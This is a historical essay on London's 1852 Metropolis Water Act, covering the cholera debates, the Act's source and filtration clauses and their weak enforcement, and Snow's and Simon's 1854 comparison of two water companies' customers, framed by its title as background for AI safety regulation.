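# London's 1852 water law and binding AI safety standards: setting rules before the cause of failure is known

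## London's water and the dispute over cholera before 1852

The Metropolis Water Act 1852, passed by the British Parliament, required London's private water companies to stop drawing from the tidal Thames and to "effectually filter" the water they sold to households. It followed two epidemics of cholera, an intestinal disease that can kill within a day, and came about thirty years before medical opinion accepted a waterborne bacterium as the cause. The Act is therefore relevant to whether a binding safety rule can do good when there is no agreement on why the failure occurs. Legislators now face that question over artificial intelligence. Developers have recorded harmful behaviour in AI systems, but researchers still dispute the failure mechanism, meaning the causal process that produces a harmful outcome. London's history offers evidence on both sides, because an earlier sanitary measure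 there was based on a mistaken mechanism and made the drinking water worse.

### Companies, sewers and cisterns

Eight private companies piped water to London: the Grand Junction, Chelsea, New River, West Middlesex and East London companies north of the Thames, and the Lambeth, Kent, and Southwark and Vauxhall companies south of it (Hamlin, *A Science of Impurity*, 1990). Some of them competed street by street until 1817, when they began to divide the city into districts with one supplier each. Witnesses told an official inquiry in 1828 that some rates had risen by as much as 400 per cent between 1818 and 1821. In 1828 the Thames provided 56 per cent of the piped supply, and the Lea, a tributary in the east, provided the other 44 per cent (Hardy, *Parish Pump to Private Pipes*, 1991).

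Both rivers carried sewage. Until about 1815 the law punished anyone who discharged it into London's sewers, which were built to drain rainwater. Household waste went into cesspools, pits that workmen emptied by hand. Bazalgette, the engineer who later rebuilt the system, writes in *On the Main Drainage of London* (1865) that the law then allowed households to drain into the sewers and, in 1847, required them to. Once house drains could join the sewers, water-closets flushed into the river. By 1828 about 140 sewers emptied into the Thames. Salmon had stopped running through London around 1820. The city's population grew from just under one million in 1801 to 2.36 million in 1851.

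Companies supplied this water for two hours or less a day, or on alternate days, and never on Sundays, so every household had to store it. Better-off families had cisterns, which they seldom cleaned. Poor families kept water in butts, tubs and buckets, generally uncovered and often next to the privy. Storage also made it harder to establish who was responsible for foul water, since a company could always blame a bad sample on the customer's cistern, and Hardy notes that disinterested witnesses often agreed.

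Shallow wells were the main alternative, and cesspools were spoiling them. By the 1840s builders were digging cesspools down to the first layer of sand so that a spring would carry off the liquid and save the cost of emptying them. In Paradise Row, Rotherhithe, a cesspool dug in about 1840 first drained the neighbouring wells and then, as it filled, sent discoloured, foul-tasting water back into them.

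Public anger came to a head in 1827, when the journalist John Wright published *The Dolphin*, a pamphlet about the Grand Junction Company's intake pipe. The pipe stood close to the mouth of the Ranelagh sewer, and a woodcut from the official report, reproduced in the Geological Society's *1828 Royal Commission*, shows them side by side. In a complaint against the company that Hardy dates to March 1828, Wright called its water "a fluid, saturated with the impurities of fifty thousand homes". Almost all the witnesses before the royal commission that followed found the water disgusting, but few thought it a serious danger to health.

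The commission tried to settle the matter by chemistry and ran into trouble that recurred in every later inquiry. Two chemists working for the Grand Junction Company let the samples settle and judged the clear liquid at the top to be as harmless as spring water. The physician William Lambe tested for decaying organic matter, which any river draining a city must contain, and condemned the supply. The commissioners then sent nearly forty samples to John Bostock, a professor of physiology. He sorted them into good, bad and middling by taste, smell and above all appearance, and only afterwards analysed the best and the worst. The analysis confirmed his sorting, with slightly over 14 grains of organic matter per gallon in the worst and 0.49 in the best. Parliament did not consider a bill.

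### Simpson's filter at Chelsea

Some companies did respond. James Simpson, engineer to the Chelsea company, experimented with ways of cleaning river water and by 1829 had finished a one-acre filter bed. He built it from loose brick, gravel and sand, and took the idea from an experimental unit of 1804 at a Scottish bleaching works, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *London's water supply and the introduction of sand filtration*. In this design, called a slow sand filter, river water stood on top of the bed and sank slowly through the sand, then drained off through the coarser material that supported it. The Institution describes Chelsea's as the first treated public water supply in the world. That is probably too generous, since Hamlin mentions numerous filtration schemes from before 1800, including municipal ones. The Science Museum's *Chelsea Water Works, New Conduit Pipe*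 makes the safer claim that Chelsea was the first company to try sand filtration on the polluted Thames.

People at the time understood the filter bed as a strainer. The best account of their reasoning is *The Troubled Water Question*, an April 1850 article about a visit to a waterworks in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*. A visiting barrister divides impurities into two classes. Earth, sand and dead vegetation are suspended in the water and will settle or strain out, but salt and alkali dissolve and can only be removed chemically. When he objects that the Thames also contains sewage and slaughterhouse waste, the engineer replies that these too are only suspended, and that four feet of sand, shells and gravel remove them completely. On this view, water was clean if it was clear. Neither man mentions the living layer that forms on the surface of the sand, which bacteriologists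 later found did much of the purifying.

Filtering was also still unusual. Twenty-one years after Simpson finished his bed, the article counted only three companies that filtered at all.

### Bad air or bad water

Cholera first struck London in 1831–32 and returned in 1848–49, when it killed more than 14,000 Londoners. Most doctors and officials explained it by some form of miasma theory, the view that epidemic disease came from air corrupted by decaying matter. Supposed sources included sewage, corpses, rotting vegetation and the breath of people already ill (Halliday, 2001, *Death and miasma in Victorian London*).

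The belief that foul air caused cholera was reasonable, because the disease did fall hardest on crowded, badly drained, foul-smelling places, and the low south bank of the Thames suffered most of all. The theory also offered an explanation for why cholera killed one person and spared the neighbour, which troubled people at the time. Hamlin considers the label misleading, because few physicians thought that air acted alone. They thought illness came from many "predisposing causes" that together wore the body down, among them stale air, crowding, drink, poor food and foul water. A doctor could therefore deplore the Thames, and say that it had made the epidemic worse, without believing that it carried cholera. The historian William Tullett also finds that surgeons and physicians often denied that smell showed whether disease-causing matter was present.

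The theory also shaped the evidence. Official statistics recorded the elevation of the districts where people died, because bad air was thought to cling to low ground. Greenhalgh (2021) points out in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* that they did not record where the dead had got their water until 1853. Until then, the routine figures could support the air explanation but could provide almost no evidence against it.

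In 1849 two doctors, John Snow in London and William Budd in Bristol, each put forward the rival view that cholera spread by a specific agent swallowed in contaminated water. Snow's argument, in a pamphlet dated 29 August 1849 and titled *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, started from the symptoms. He reasoned that diseases that poison the blood begin with shivering, headache and a quickened pulse, but cholera begins in the gut, and the loss of fluid is enough to explain the later symptoms. He concluded that an agent that attacks the gut first has probably entered by the mouth, and that its likeliest source is the excretions of the sick.

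He then cited two small outbreaks as evidence. In Horsleydown, south of the river, two courts of poor cottages stood back to back, shared a drain for their privies and lay beside the same open sewer. In one court, Surrey Buildings, slops thrown into a gutter leaked into the well. Eleven people died there within two weeks, in seven of the fourteen houses, while the other court had one death. The surveyor who examined both found no difference between them except the well.

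The second outbreak hit Albion Terrace in Wandsworth Road, a row of seventeen respectable houses whose water tanks were connected by pipes, so that dirt in one could reach them all. A drain burst in a storm on 26 July 1849. The first resident fell ill two days later, and by 13 August twenty people had died, besides four or five who had fled. Gavin Milroy, reporting to the government's General Board of Health, blamed an open sewer 400 feet away, the smell from the kitchen sinks and a heap of rubbish in one cellar. Snow replied that none of the nineteen houses between that sewer and the terrace had a case, and that sinks stank all over London after the same storm. The two houses flooded by the drain, where the stench was worst, had only diarrhoea and mild attacks. The water explanation clearly fits this outbreak better.

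The evidence across London was more open to dispute. By late August the districts south of the Thames had lost 7.95 people per thousand, against 1.10 in the north and 2.48 in the centre, and all the southern water companies drew from the sewage-laden stretch of the river. But the south was also low-lying and poor. Snow replied that parts of the centre, which drank the New River Company's water from Hertfordshire, were just as crowded and smelled just as bad. He offered his opinions "not as matters of certainty" but as more probable than the alternatives, and admitted that he could not explain why the men of Surrey Buildings had escaped when the women and children had not.

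Better evidence for legislators appeared in 1851 in *On the Mode of Propagation of Cholera*, a paper Snow read to the Epidemiological Society that May and June. Exeter had 1,135 cases of cholera in 1832. The city then began taking its water from two miles upstream, well above the reach of the tide, and in 1849 it had about 20 cases, nearly half of them in new arrivals. A comparison of one town across seventeen years proves little, since much else may have changed. But this one concerned a remedy that Parliament could order, and Snow published it before the Act passed.

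Budd was more specific than Snow about the cause of cholera. In *Malignant Cholera*, dated 27 September 1849, he identified the agent as a fungus that two Bristol colleagues had seen under the microscope in patients' excreta. London microscopists soon found the same bodies in people without cholera, and decided that some of them were not organisms at all. Budd was right about how cholera spread, but his mistake about the organism made both claims easier to dismiss.

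The theory that water spread cholera was in print nearly three years before the 1852 Act, contrary to a common account that Parliament acted before anyone had suspected water. Few doctors believed the theory. Hamlin judges the first version of Snow's pamphlet hard to distinguish from the many other speculations about cholera in those years, and most physicians thought it simplistic to blame a single cause. Officials had still not accepted the theory when Snow died in 1858.

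### Flushing the cesspools into the river

Meanwhile, the belief in bad air had led to a large programme of works. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the sanitary movement, had argued in an 1842 report that impure air was the main cause of disease. He saw water mainly as a way to wash filth out of towns and gave little attention to what people drank. By this reasoning, a cesspool under a house constantly endangered everyone who breathed the air above it, and its contents had to be removed quickly. In 1847 an Act required houses to drain into the sewers, and a single Metropolitan Commission of Sewers replaced eight local bodies. Bazalgette records that within about six years thirty thousand cesspools were gone and all house and street refuse went into the river. Several water companies were still pumping from the river in or near London.

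If the water theory was right, the programme moved the agent of cholera from pits, where it threatened the nearest wells, into water pipes that served whole districts. Snow listed "the emptying of sewers into the drinking water of the community" among the chief ways the disease could spread.

Nobody can calculate a death toll from these facts, and Bazalgette does not give one. The river had been deteriorating since about 1815 as the population grew and people chose to install water-closets, so the commission sped up a decline it had not begun. Removing cesspools must also have spared some wells from contamination. Still, the effect on the river is clear, and Hardy cites a historian of the Thames who calls it "putrid, noisome and dead" by 1850.

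Chadwick wanted London's sewage to go to farms and a purer source to replace the Thames. Instead, London flushed its sewage into the river without replacing it as a source of drinking water. Miasma theory made this seem tolerable, because a stinking river some streets away seemed less dangerous than a stinking pit below the floorboards. Yet the same theory gave people reasons to want cleaner water. Chadwick's colleagues at the General Board of Health thought that decaying matter in the air could dissolve in water and make it harmful, and their 1850 report attributed cholera partly to polluted supplies. A wrong theory could thus lead people to support both a harmful measure and a useful one within a few years.

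### What a water law could specify

In October 1849, the Spectator's *The Water Question* reported that Londoners were united in demanding good, cheap and plentiful water but disagreed about where to get it. By one count, there were 25 competing schemes. A legislature in that position can write several kinds of safety rule, some of which require it to know more than others.

A source rule limits where an input may come from, such as a ban on taking water from the tidal Thames. Enforcing that ban takes little more than a map. A process rule requires the supplier to take certain steps, such as filtering river water through sand before it enters the mains, whatever the result. A performance standard sets a measurable result that the product must meet, such as a maximum number of bacteria in a cubic centimetre of water.

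Only the last of these requires a measurement of the water itself, and in 1852 nobody could measure whatever carried cholera. Chemists and reformers had to use proxies, measurable things that stand in for a danger that cannot be measured. The oldest proxy was clearness, which could mislead. In John Snow's samples from Albion Terrace, water from one tank ran quite clear through filter paper but still tasted disagreeable and held dissolved organic matter. Water from another tank, left to ferment, became tasteless and chemically indistinguishable from the spring water that fed it. Snow concluded that putrefaction had removed all animal and vegetable impurity, but he could not tell whether it had also removed the agent of cholera.

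Chadwick preferred to judge water by its hardness, the mineral content that stops soap from lathering. Hardness had nothing to do with cholera, but a simple soap test measured it reliably, and by one estimate hard water wasted £630,000 worth of soap a year in London. The physician Arthur Hill Hassall relied on the microscope and in 1850 published drawings of the creatures in each company's water. Reformers took the creatures as proof that the water was filthy. The companies' witnesses replied that such creatures ate decaying matter and would have died in truly foul water, so their presence showed that the river was cleaning itself.

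The water companies' chemists tested for hydrogen sulphide, the gas that smells of rotten eggs. They argued that it was a sign of sewage and what made sewage dangerous, and they found too little of it to condemn the supply. Hamlin remarks that they seemed to have invented something to look for that they could then show was absent. The water Londoners were already drinking would have met a legal limit based on their test.

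In 1851 the government asked three independent chemists to assess London's water. They measured between three hundredths and one tenth of a grain of organic nitrogen per gallon, thought the animal matter this implied was "probably unimportant", and warned that the rivers would get fouler as towns upstream built sewers. Their report contained no number that Parliament could have used as a limit. The bill that ministers introduced the next year covered where the companies took their water and how they treated it, without setting a numerical limit.

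## What the 1852 Act required and who was to check

Lord Seymour, the minister in charge of public works, introduced the government's water bill on 6 February 1852. According to *Commons Chamber*, Hansard's record of the debate, he told the Commons that he would be "very sorry to be answerable for the water supply of the metropolis". He thought Parliament had heard enough evidence to forbid one source, the tidal Thames. He also wanted the companies to filter their water and cover their reservoirs in town, but otherwise to keep running their own businesses. He called this "a controlling Bill". The government changed soon afterwards, and Seymour's successor, Lord John Manners, took over the bill but did not at first promise to support it. It became law on 1 July 1852.

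### The clauses

The companies had a little over three years to stop taking water from the tidal river, and another four months to start filtering their water. Their main duties were as follows.

| Section | What a company had to do | From | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take no domestic water from the Thames below Teddington Lock, or from the tidal parts of its tributaries | 31 August 1855 | Source rule |
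| 2 | Roof over reservoirs within five miles of St Paul's Cathedral, unless it filtered the water afterwards | 31 August 1855 | Process rule |
| 3 | Carry domestic water in pipes or covered channels, unless it filtered the water before distribution | 31 December 1855 | Process rule |
| 4 | "Effectually filter" domestic water before it entered the distribution pipes, with an exception for some well water | 31 December 1855 | Process rule |
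| 5–8 | Give the Board of Trade three months' notice of any new source and obtain its approval | Whenever it wanted a new source | Source rule |
| 15 | Keep up a constant supply of "pure and wholesome" water at high pressure, if enough customers on a main asked for it | 1857 | Performance standard in part |

Teddington Lock marks the upper limit of the tide on the Thames. Below it, the rising tide could carry London's sewage back upstream to the companies' intakes.

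Sections 2 and 3 both exempted a company that filtered its water afterwards. According to Hansard's report of the committee stage, one member tried to remove this exemption for reservoirs because he doubted that filtering could make water from the reservoir in the park fit to drink. The House left the clause unchanged. Filtration thus became the remedy for most of what might go wrong between the river and the customer, so the Act's description of it mattered a great deal.

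Section 4 required every company to "effectually filter all water supplied by them within the metropolis for domestic use". It did not specify a depth of sand, a speed of flow or a test for the filtered water. The word "effectually" implies a result, so owning a filter bed was not enough to comply, but Parliament did not define that result. The London County Council's medical officer quoted the section in his report for 1892 and wrote that, until then, the accepted interpretation had been that water complied if it was free from suspended matter, which was the old proxy of clearness. Thirty-six years after the duty began, he thought an authoritative definition was obviously needed.

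The exception covered water that a company pumped from wells into a covered reservoir or aqueduct, as long as it was never exposed to the air or later mixed with unfiltered water. Parliament treated groundwater as clean until air or river water reached it. This fits the belief at the time that foul air could taint water, though the reason Seymour had given for covering reservoirs was simply to keep objectionable matter out.

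Only section 15 described the water customers were to receive. Its key phrase, "pure and wholesome water", was already in the *Waterworks Clauses Act, 1847* (Irish Statute Book), which required suppliers to provide such water constantly, at enough pressure to reach the top storey of the highest houses, unless a company's own Act excused it from constant pressure. An engineer could check the pressure by opening a tap on the top floor. Nobody had a comparable check for wholesomeness, the part of the standard that concerned health, and the standard set no number for it.

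Under section 15, customers were entitled to a constant supply only if four-fifths of them met certain conditions. One common summary instead describes a duty on the companies to provide it to at least four-fifths of the inhabitants of each district by 1857. The clause before the committee required four-fifths of the inhabitants served by a main to have installed suitable pipes and fittings. An amendment then also required a written request from "four-fifths of the owners and occupiers on such main". One member called it physically impossible to collect so many applications. Another defended the threshold because the minority would have to pay for new fittings in their own houses. A critic replied that Wolverhampton had made the change for 16s. 6d. a house.

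The politicians who introduced the replacement law in 1871 understood the clause in the same way. According to Hansard, Bruce told the Commons that constant supply had depended on an application from four-fifths of the inhabitants, and the Earl of Morley told the Lords that this condition had made the provision inoperative. Hardy's figures support Morley's claim. Only 10.3 per cent of the houses the companies served had constant supply in 1874, most of them in the East London Company's district, where the company had adopted it as a policy. Everyone else still had to store water at home, where it could get dirty again.

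### Complaints instead of routine inspection

The 1852 Act gave the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, two roles. Under sections 5 to 8 it examined proposals for new sources. Under sections 9 to 12 it could respond to a complaint by appointing someone to investigate, receiving a report and serving notice on the company. These powers were narrower than those Seymour had considered. In his February speech he spoke of letting the government appoint an inspector to report on water quality, and of keeping the sources of supply under government inspection. The Act did not send inspectors round the waterworks, and a standing official, the Water Examiner, came only with the Act of 1871.

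Members disagreed about how much government control the bill created. Manners told the Commons that it introduced "the principle of Government interference and control", according to Hansard's *Metropolis Water Supply Bill*. Viscount Ebrington, who opposed the bill, found no efficient government control even in the clauses Manners had amended. Both were right, because Parliament had never before placed all the London companies under a general regulator for water quality, but the regulator had no duty to inspect a filter bed until somebody complained about the water.

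A Board of Trade inspector investigated the East London Company's 1866 breach in response to a petition from East End residents (Luckin, 1977, *The Final Catastrophe*). A system that relies on complaints works best for faults that customers can detect. Householders could complain of mud, smell or a dry pipe, but they could not detect the most dangerous fault, the presence of whatever carried cholera, or tell whether clear water had been filtered.

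In 1856, soon after the filtration duty began, the government printed the General Board of Health's *Reports to the Right Hon. William Cowper*, on London's water under the Act, but this was not a continuing check on each company's works. The Board of Trade also held the power to punish. In 1872 an MP asked its president whether he meant to use the Acts of 1852 and 1871 "to inflict penalties" for poor filtration, as Hansard records. He answered that the new Water Examiner had specially examined two companies' reservoirs and filter beds. A company would thus face a penalty only if the Board of Trade learned of a breach and chose to act.

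### Why Parliament acted

The cholera of 1849 and public disgust at the river had made a law likely. The disgust was still strong in 1852. Sir Benjamin Hall amused the Commons by comparing the creatures in the Lambeth Company's water to the beasts in the windows of the new Houses of Parliament. Another member, Baillie Cochrane, complained that people in Jacob's Island, a riverside slum, had to drink from filthy ditches. According to Hansard's report of 25 March, he added that the New River Company had cleaned one of its reservoirs no more than once in a hundred years.

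Most of the argument, however, was about who should own and run the supply. The General Board of Health wanted commissioners answerable to Parliament. The government's bill of 1851 would have merged the companies. Mowatt, the member for Penryn, introduced a rival bill on the same day as Seymour. It would have divided London into seventeen districts, whose ratepayers would elect boards to manage both water and drainage. Forty-one central commissioners would be chosen from the elected members. Seymour objected that London had no municipal corporation that could take on the work, and that new, inexperienced bodies would cause long delays. He cited Edinburgh, which had the power to manage its own water but had handed the task to a private company.

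In Luckin's view, the dispute of these years centred more on political and economic control than on what unsafe water did to health. He concludes that the clauses on reservoirs and filtration were not devised specifically to prevent epidemics of cholera and typhoid. He adds that London's medical officers still doubted Snow and Budd's theory of waterborne disease a dozen years later, so it can hardly have guided Parliament in 1852.

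The speeches largely support him. Mowatt complained about the source of the water, its distribution and its price. When he mentioned cholera, he was arguing that the rich should help pay for the water of the poor, because epidemics started among the poor and spread to the rich. Both he and Ebrington spoke at length about the water's hardness, which Ebrington thought cost London at least £1 million a year.

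But Luckin's point has a limit, because Mowatt also told the House that London had between 15,000 and 16,000 preventable deaths a year, and he traced most of them to bad water and bad sewerage. Members did want healthier water, in the same general way that they wanted cleaner streets. But they knew of no specific disease agent that the filter had to stop, which helps explain why nobody pressed for a definition of "effectually".

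### The companies' terms

The companies fought hardest over money. In March 1852 Manners presented Parliament with a scale of charges for poorer houses. Sir John Johnstone said that enforcing it "would amount to confiscation of their property". According to Ebrington, ministers had withdrawn the uniform scale by the bill's committee stage, along with later clauses meant to make the companies compete. Each company instead obtained a private Act, which generally capped its charges at 4 per cent of a house's rental value, or 5 per cent for the East London Company.

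Mowatt considered this a very good bargain for the companies, which had usually charged between 2 and 3½ per cent. He calculated that the bill for his own house in Devonshire Place could rise from £9 a year to £14 11s. 3d., including separate charges for four water-closets and a bath. He expected the companies' income across London to rise from £440,000 a year to at least £600,000. The Earl of Lonsdale, who introduced the bill in the Lords, thought their average profit would fall from about 7 per cent to 4 (Hansard, *Metropolis Water Supply Bill*). Both forecasts could be right, because the companies had to raise new capital for works upriver and would have to pay a return on it. Each man was also arguing a case when he made his forecast.

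Some companies also disputed the value of filtering. Ebrington recalled that the chemists who gave evidence tended to favour whichever company was paying them. One, employed by a company that did not filter, had testified that its rivals' filter beds were worse than useless because they added "a taint of organic slime" to the water. The slime was probably the living layer that the filters needed to clean the water, though nobody present could have known that. Parliament required filters despite the chemist's objection.

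Mowatt wanted to postpone the bill. He said that as many as seventy members of the House had an interest in the water companies, repeating a public claim that nobody had denied. Thomas Duncombe answered that the bill's imperfections were no reason to go without it for another year. He also teased Ebrington, a former Commissioner of Sewers, for discharging about ten million cubic feet of filth into the river whose smell he now deplored. Mowatt gave up when he saw that the House was against him.

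The Lords had even less time, since Hansard's *Minutes* place the third reading in the Commons on 21 June, ten days before the bill became law. The Earl of Shaftesbury protested that the Lords could neither hear evidence nor read it. The Earl of Derby, the prime minister, admitted that they would be passing the bill without due deliberation, but urged them to pass it because, after years of inquiry, the interests involved had finally agreed on a measure and might not agree again. He particularly stressed the promise of constant supply, which turned out to be the weakest part of the Act.

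The companies' consent also gave them some protection. When a rival company sought entry to London in March 1853, Bouverie told the Commons that admitting it would break faith with the existing companies before they had a chance to show what the new regulations could do. According to Hansard, Manners also opposed the newcomer, citing the commitment made the year before.

### What the Act left out

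The largest omission was sewage. According to the Geological Society's *1852 Metropolis Water Act*, the Act moved the intakes but did nothing about what went into the river. Opponents had warned that the water above the new boundary was not clean. Ebrington said the Thames above Teddington was the main drain of a district with more than half a million inhabitants. One witness, retained by a company, had reported a foul smell in water taken from Thames Ditton, upstream of the lock and close to the site of Lambeth's new works.

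Mowatt also quoted the physician William Lambe, who had found more solid matter in water from Teddington than in water from below Blackfriars Bridge. This was weak evidence, because the residue from evaporated river water contains a lot of harmless chalk. Moving upstream still took the companies away from the sewage of more than two million people. This reduced the danger and left the filters to deal with the rest.

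The Act also regulated water companies but not wells. This gap mattered most in districts that pipes had hardly reached. When the medical officer for Fulham had 1,009 houses inspected in 1856, 758 depended on wells and only 147 had company water, according to Hardy. The Act did not require companies to connect every house either. The number of houses with no supply at all was uncertain. Cochrane said 17,400, but a contributor to Household Words, in an article reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, had put it at 70,000 out of about 300,000.

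### The companies move upriver

The Lambeth Company was the first to move, but not because of the Act. It had decided to leave central London in 1847, and the Illustrated London News showed the opening of its new works at Seething Wells, near Thames Ditton, on 3 April 1852, three months before the bill became law. Seymour had praised the project in his speech introducing the bill. The Geological Society's account, in which Lambeth complied quickly with the new legislation, therefore has the order wrong. Parliament was requiring the other companies to do what Lambeth had already shown to be feasible.

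Three companies moved to Hampton, which Twickenham Museum's *Waterworkers* describes as the first place above the lock with suitable land. They built their new works there between 1853 and 1855. The West Middlesex came from Hammersmith, and the Southwark and Vauxhall had been drawing its water near Battersea. The Grand Junction came from Brentford, where it had moved in 1835 from a site beside the Ranelagh sewer, according to the Geological Society's *Water Monopoly*. The Chelsea Company moved in 1856, after the general deadline, to a site beside the Lambeth Company. A notice in The Gazette describes a drain that Chelsea planned to join to one of Lambeth's at Thames Ditton.

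Companies that did not draw from the Thames had less to change. The East London Company moved its intake further up the Lea. The New River Company's source was already beyond the reach of the tide. The Kent Company used the Ravensbourne, a small tributary in the south-east, until 1862, then switched to deep wells.

The slowest part of this timetable affected south London. The Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall companies had once competed, and Mowatt reminded the Commons that each had laid pipes in parts of the other's district. From 1852 until 1855, neighbours in those areas could be drinking water from opposite ends of the polluted river. Cholera returned before Southwark and Vauxhall had moved its intake.

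## The 1854 epidemic as a test of cleaner water

Cholera returned to London in August 1853, faded over the winter and broke out again in July 1854. By then the Lambeth Company had moved upriver to Thames Ditton, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew foul water from the river at Battersea, which the Act allowed until August 1855.

In November 1853, William Farr, the chief statistician at the General Register Office, first noticed that districts taking part of their water from the Lambeth company were losing fewer people to cholera than districts supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall alone. The two groups of districts had fared no differently in 1849. This was weak evidence, since the districts might also have differed in wealth or dampness. Snow explained in the 1855 edition of his book on cholera that it was much better to compare neighbours in streets where both companies had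 laid pipes. About 300,000 people, rich and poor, lived in the area that both companies served.

Researchers now call this a natural experiment, meaning an event outside their control that exposes one group of people to something and spares another. De Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, count it among the earliest and best-known examples. They stress that such a study depends on the groups being divided "as-if randomised", meaning that whatever decides who belongs to which group does not otherwise affect the outcome. Nobody can prove this, but in south London it is unusually plausible. Owners and occupiers had chosen their water company years earlier, when the two companies were competing for customers and selling almost equally foul water, so they could not have been choosing the cleaner supply.

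### Snow's inquiry

Snow set out to learn the water supply of every house where someone had died. He began in mid-August 1854 in Kennington, where 44 people had died by August 12. Thirty-eight of the deaths were in houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water, four in houses with Lambeth water and two in houses with wells.

Few residents could tell Snow which company supplied their water, because landlords paid the water rate for poorer tenants and often lived elsewhere. Snow asked for receipts, and where there were none he took a small bottle of water to test with silver nitrate, which reacts with common salt to form a white solid. The Battersea water held about 38 grains of salt per gallon that summer, because dry weather had let sea water travel far up the river. The Ditton water held less than one grain, so he could tell them apart at a glance.

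John Joseph Whiting, a medical man, made similar inquiries in the districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied. After 26 August, Farr had the local registrars take over. They could not test water or pursue landlords, and they failed to identify the water supply in 601 of the 3,564 deaths they handled. Snow combined all the results in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), the source of these figures.

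| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall deaths | Lambeth deaths | Southwark and Vauxhall, per 10,000 people | Lambeth, per 10,000 people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July to 5 August | 286 | 14 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| 6 to 26 August | 977 | 84 | 36.7 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| 27 August to 4 November | 2,443 | 313 | 91.7 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| Whole epidemic, sharing out the unknown cases | 4,267 | 473 | 160 | 27 | 5.9 |

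The ratio fell as the epidemic went on. Snow thought that river water had caused nearly all the early cases, and that the disease later spread from person to person, reaching Lambeth's customers too. Some of them would also have eaten and drunk away from home.

### Simon's official report

John Simon, medical officer to the General Board of Health, reported on the same question in May 1856. The board had obtained lists of the houses each company served, and its staff compared them with the death registers for both recent epidemics. According to Simon's *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London*, about 166,906 people lived in houses supplied by Lambeth, and 611 of them died of cholera in 1853–54. About 268,171 people lived in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 3,476 of them died. The death rate was 37 per 10,000 in Lambeth's houses and 130 per 10,000 in Southwark and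 Vauxhall's, three and a half times as high.

The totals included some areas supplied almost entirely by Southwark and Vauxhall, and those might have been unhealthier for other reasons. Simon therefore left out eleven such sub-districts, the small areas used for registering deaths. The remaining twenty had more than 365,000 people, divided almost equally between the two companies. Lambeth's customers there still died at less than a third of the rate of Southwark and Vauxhall's customers.

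He then narrowed the comparison to 45 streets where the two companies' mains ran side by side and each company served 1,517 houses. Lambeth's houses had 57 deaths and Southwark and Vauxhall's had 164. If the water had made no difference, each group would have had about 110. Simon offered these streets as a convenient example, not a random sample. Still, people in the same street shared the same air and drains and were probably about equally poor, so it is hard to explain the gap by anything except the water.

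The comparison with 1848–49 also shows whether Lambeth's customers had always been healthier. In that epidemic both companies pumped from the dirty part of the river, and Simon thought Lambeth's water was worse. The table gives his death rates per 10,000 people.

| Cause of death and company | 1848–49 | 1853–54 |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera, Lambeth | 125 | 37 |
| Cholera, Southwark and Vauxhall | 118 | 130 |
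| Diarrhoea, Lambeth | 29 | 21 |
| Diarrhoea, Southwark and Vauxhall | 27 | 33 |

Lambeth's cholera rate had been slightly higher than Southwark and Vauxhall's, but it fell by 70 per cent after the company moved its water intake, while Southwark and Vauxhall's rose by a tenth. If Lambeth's rate had also risen by a tenth, it would have reached about 138 per 10,000. The actual rate was 37, which is 73 per cent lower. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares the change in one group with the change in another, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally.

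Cholera mortality among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers rose even though the second epidemic was generally milder. Mortality fell by about a quarter in houses in these districts whose water supply Simon could not identify, much as it did across London. He attributed the rise among the company's customers to the growth of the city and its drains, which had put still more sewage into the river at Battersea.

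The earlier rates are less certain than the later ones. Simon had no count of each company's customers in 1848–49, so he assumed that one in eleven of the houses of 1853–54 had not yet been built. This puts Lambeth's earlier rate at 127 rather than 125, which makes no practical difference. Both companies had also gained customers between the epidemics, so some of the houses in the comparison must have used wells or other sources in 1849.

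Diarrhoea followed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference between the companies. In 1853–54, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died of it 57 per cent more often than Lambeth's. Simon expected the difference to be smaller because diarrhoea was always present in England and had many causes besides bad water.

### What the delay cost

Simon's figures show 611 deaths among Lambeth's 166,906 customers. At that rate, about 982 of Southwark and Vauxhall's 268,171 customers would have died. The actual number was 3,476, so there would have been about 2,490 fewer deaths, a reduction of 72 per cent.

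Simon wrote that two-thirds would have escaped, which is about 2,320 people. That fraction is slightly lower than his own totals imply, but it matches the 45 streets, where Lambeth's houses had 65 per cent fewer deaths. Snow's rates of 160 and 27 give a higher estimate of about 3,540 avoidable deaths, or 83 per cent. London as a whole had 10,738 cholera deaths in 1853–54, according to Coleman's lecture *Methodology of Economics* (2022). On Simon's estimate, one company's delay in changing its source caused about 22 per cent of the city's deaths.

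Even this may be too low. Cholera also spread from person to person, so fewer cases in Southwark and Vauxhall's houses would have meant fewer in Lambeth's. Snow went further, claiming that if Southwark and Vauxhall had finished its new waterworks as quickly as Lambeth, the epidemic would have been largely confined to people who worked on or around ships and to the poor who took water straight from the river or tidal ditches. That is probably too strong, since he also traced a severe outbreak north of the river to a contaminated well.

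Not all of these deaths can be blamed on the Act's deadline. To prevent them, Southwark and Vauxhall would have had to switch by July 1854, two years after the Act passed. Lambeth had taken about five years to open its new works after deciding to move. A company that began work only when Parliament required it to might have been unable to meet a deadline in early 1854.

But the company could have started earlier, as Lambeth did. Simon recalled that its directors had called the Battersea water "unexceptionably good", and that its chairman had opposed a new source as "a wholly uncalled-for expenditure of capital". He calculated that two-thirds of the 4,805 customers of both companies who died in 1848–49, or about 3,200 more people, would also have lived if the Act had come a few years sooner. Parliament's long dispute over who should own the water supply probably led to more deaths than the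 three years it then gave the companies to comply.

### Weak points in the data

Snow and Simon agreed on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Snow blamed Simon's method for the smaller ratio. Many houses in Lambeth and Newington had no number, or shared one with another house in the street, and poor tenants often gave the registrar the wrong number. Matching the lists on paper therefore put some deaths under the wrong company. Since far more deaths occurred among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers, most errors made the Lambeth company look worse.

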